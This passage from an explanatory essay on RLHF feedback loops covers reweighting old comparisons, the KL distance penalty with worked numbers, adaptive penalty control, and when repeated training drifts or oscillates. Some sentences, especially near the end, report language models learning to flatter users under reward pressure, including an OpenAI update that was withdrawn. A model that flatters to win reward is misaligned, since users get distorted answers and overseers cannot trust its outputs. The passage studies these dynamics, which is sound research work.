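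Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without collecting new comparisons. They weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current language model is than the original to produce that pair of answers. If the current model is three times as likely to give one answer and half as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. This method produced better summaries and chatbot answers than standard training. But the weights become more uneven as the language model moves further from the original, so a few old comparisons can dominate the estimate. New comparisons avoid that problem but require more human labour.

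Whether fresh data help or harm seems to depend mostly on what the reward model can represent and retain. A reward model that can only fit a straight line between length and quality will misjudge longer answers however often it is retrained. One with enough capacity, trained on both short and long answers, can learn that quality peaks at a middle length. The judges in these repeated-training experiments were all models with fixed preferences, so the results don't cover users whose tastes change as they talk to the system.

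### A penalty on distance

The usual safeguard within a round is the penalty on distance from a reference model, normally the one at the start of reinforcement learning. Developers measure this distance by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes its own answers than the reference does. If it makes each of them 20 times as probable, the distance is ln 20, or about 3. Training then maximises

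predicted reward − β · distance,

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, a reward advantage of R multiplies an answer's odds by e^(R/β). Suppose the reference is equally likely to give either of two answers and the reward favours one by 1. With β = 2, the trained model gives that answer 62% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time.

The penalty acts as damping in that a larger β makes the language model respond less to each change in the reward model. If the reference stays fixed, the penalty also keeps pulling the language model back towards it, which can limit drift, as Hardt's penalty on large predictions does.

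Some developers periodically replace the reference with a newer model, which weakens the pull towards the original. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reference that combines the latest and original models, giving the latest a weight of α. Suppose two answers start with even odds and each round's reward multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.5. With α = 0, the better answer's share stays at 60%. With α = 0.9, its log-odds grow to ten times their level at α = 0, and its share settles at 98.3%. With α = 1, each penalty applies only to distance from the previous version, and the share climbs towards 100%. Weakening the pull towards the original model thus turns a mild preference into an almost exclusive one. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of answers when people's preferences follow a consistent enough ranking.

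Developers can also adjust β during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this in an early application of RLHF to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They set a target distance and updated the penalty by

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e),

where e is the relative error in distance, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 and the measured distance is 15, the error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. Because β carries over from one update to the next, this is a form of integral control, and the limit on each change works like the ARPANET's cap on changes in link cost.

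This controller adds a second, negative feedback loop around the first. It regulates how far the language model moves but does not measure whether the movement improves its answers. A model at the target distance may have learned to be more accurate or to flatter.

### Whether such training ever oscillates

Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training can oscillate when preferences form a cycle. Suppose most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen if they judge each pair by a different quality or if different people judge different pairs. If the model mostly gives answer A, most comparisons are against A, so C does well and becomes more common. Training then favours B, which beats C, and after that A, which beats B.

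Their model uses a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Let each answer win against the next with probability ½ + a, and let λ be the share of comparison answers that comes from the latest model. An even mix of the three answers is an equilibrium. Each round rotates a small deviation from it and multiplies its size by

√(α² + a²λ²/(3β²)).

The deviation grows if this is above 1. Suppose a is 0.4 (each answer wins 90% of the time), α is 0.5, and all comparison answers come from the latest model. With β = 0.25, the deviation grows by about 5% a round and completes a cycle in about six rounds. With β = 0.5, it shrinks by about a third each round and the mix settles.

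With α = 1, the factor is above 1 however large β is. Penalising distance from the previous version makes each step smaller, but the steps still push the mix around the equilibrium rather than back towards it. Penalising distance from a fixed original model pulls the mix back. Mixing in comparisons from an older model also helps, because they do not change with the latest answers.

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with preferences built from human ratings of real answers. For each pair, they chose one rated quality at random and used it to decide which answer people would prefer. This gave 118 sets of four answers with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. In many of the cyclic sets, the answers' probabilities oscillated, and the swings tended to be larger with a higher α or a weaker penalty. But the random choice of quality helped create the cycles, since judging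 every pair by the same quality could not produce one. The simulations also used a formula to update the probabilities of four fixed answers, rather than training a language model.

The work on alignment collapse found drift rather than oscillation. In one of its artificial experiments, a plot of the model's path seemed to show oscillation, but true quality did not oscillate. Gauthier and colleagues also prove that an idealised linear loop moves steadily to a worse equilibrium. The proof assumes that the reward model learns slowly, and the same reward model can produce oscillation if it learns faster. In the example of answer length, the loop multiplier at the equilibrium is about 1 − 105η, where η is the reward model's learning rate. At η = 0.005 the multiplier is 0.48, so the length settles smoothly. At η = 0.025 it is −1.6, and the length keeps swinging between about 2 and 5.

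Gauthier and colleagues informally describe another pattern, in which the language model may already have shifted to a different overrated kind of answer by the time retraining corrects the first. The model's answers would keep changing, but this is oscillation only if it keeps returning to the same kinds of answer. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues ran for four rounds, which is probably too few to tell.

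In the accounts from live services, behaviour moved in one direction, with Cursor's model asking more questions and OpenAI's flattering users more. Cursor then changed the reward and OpenAI withdrew the update, so neither account shows whether the behaviour would eventually have reversed on its own.
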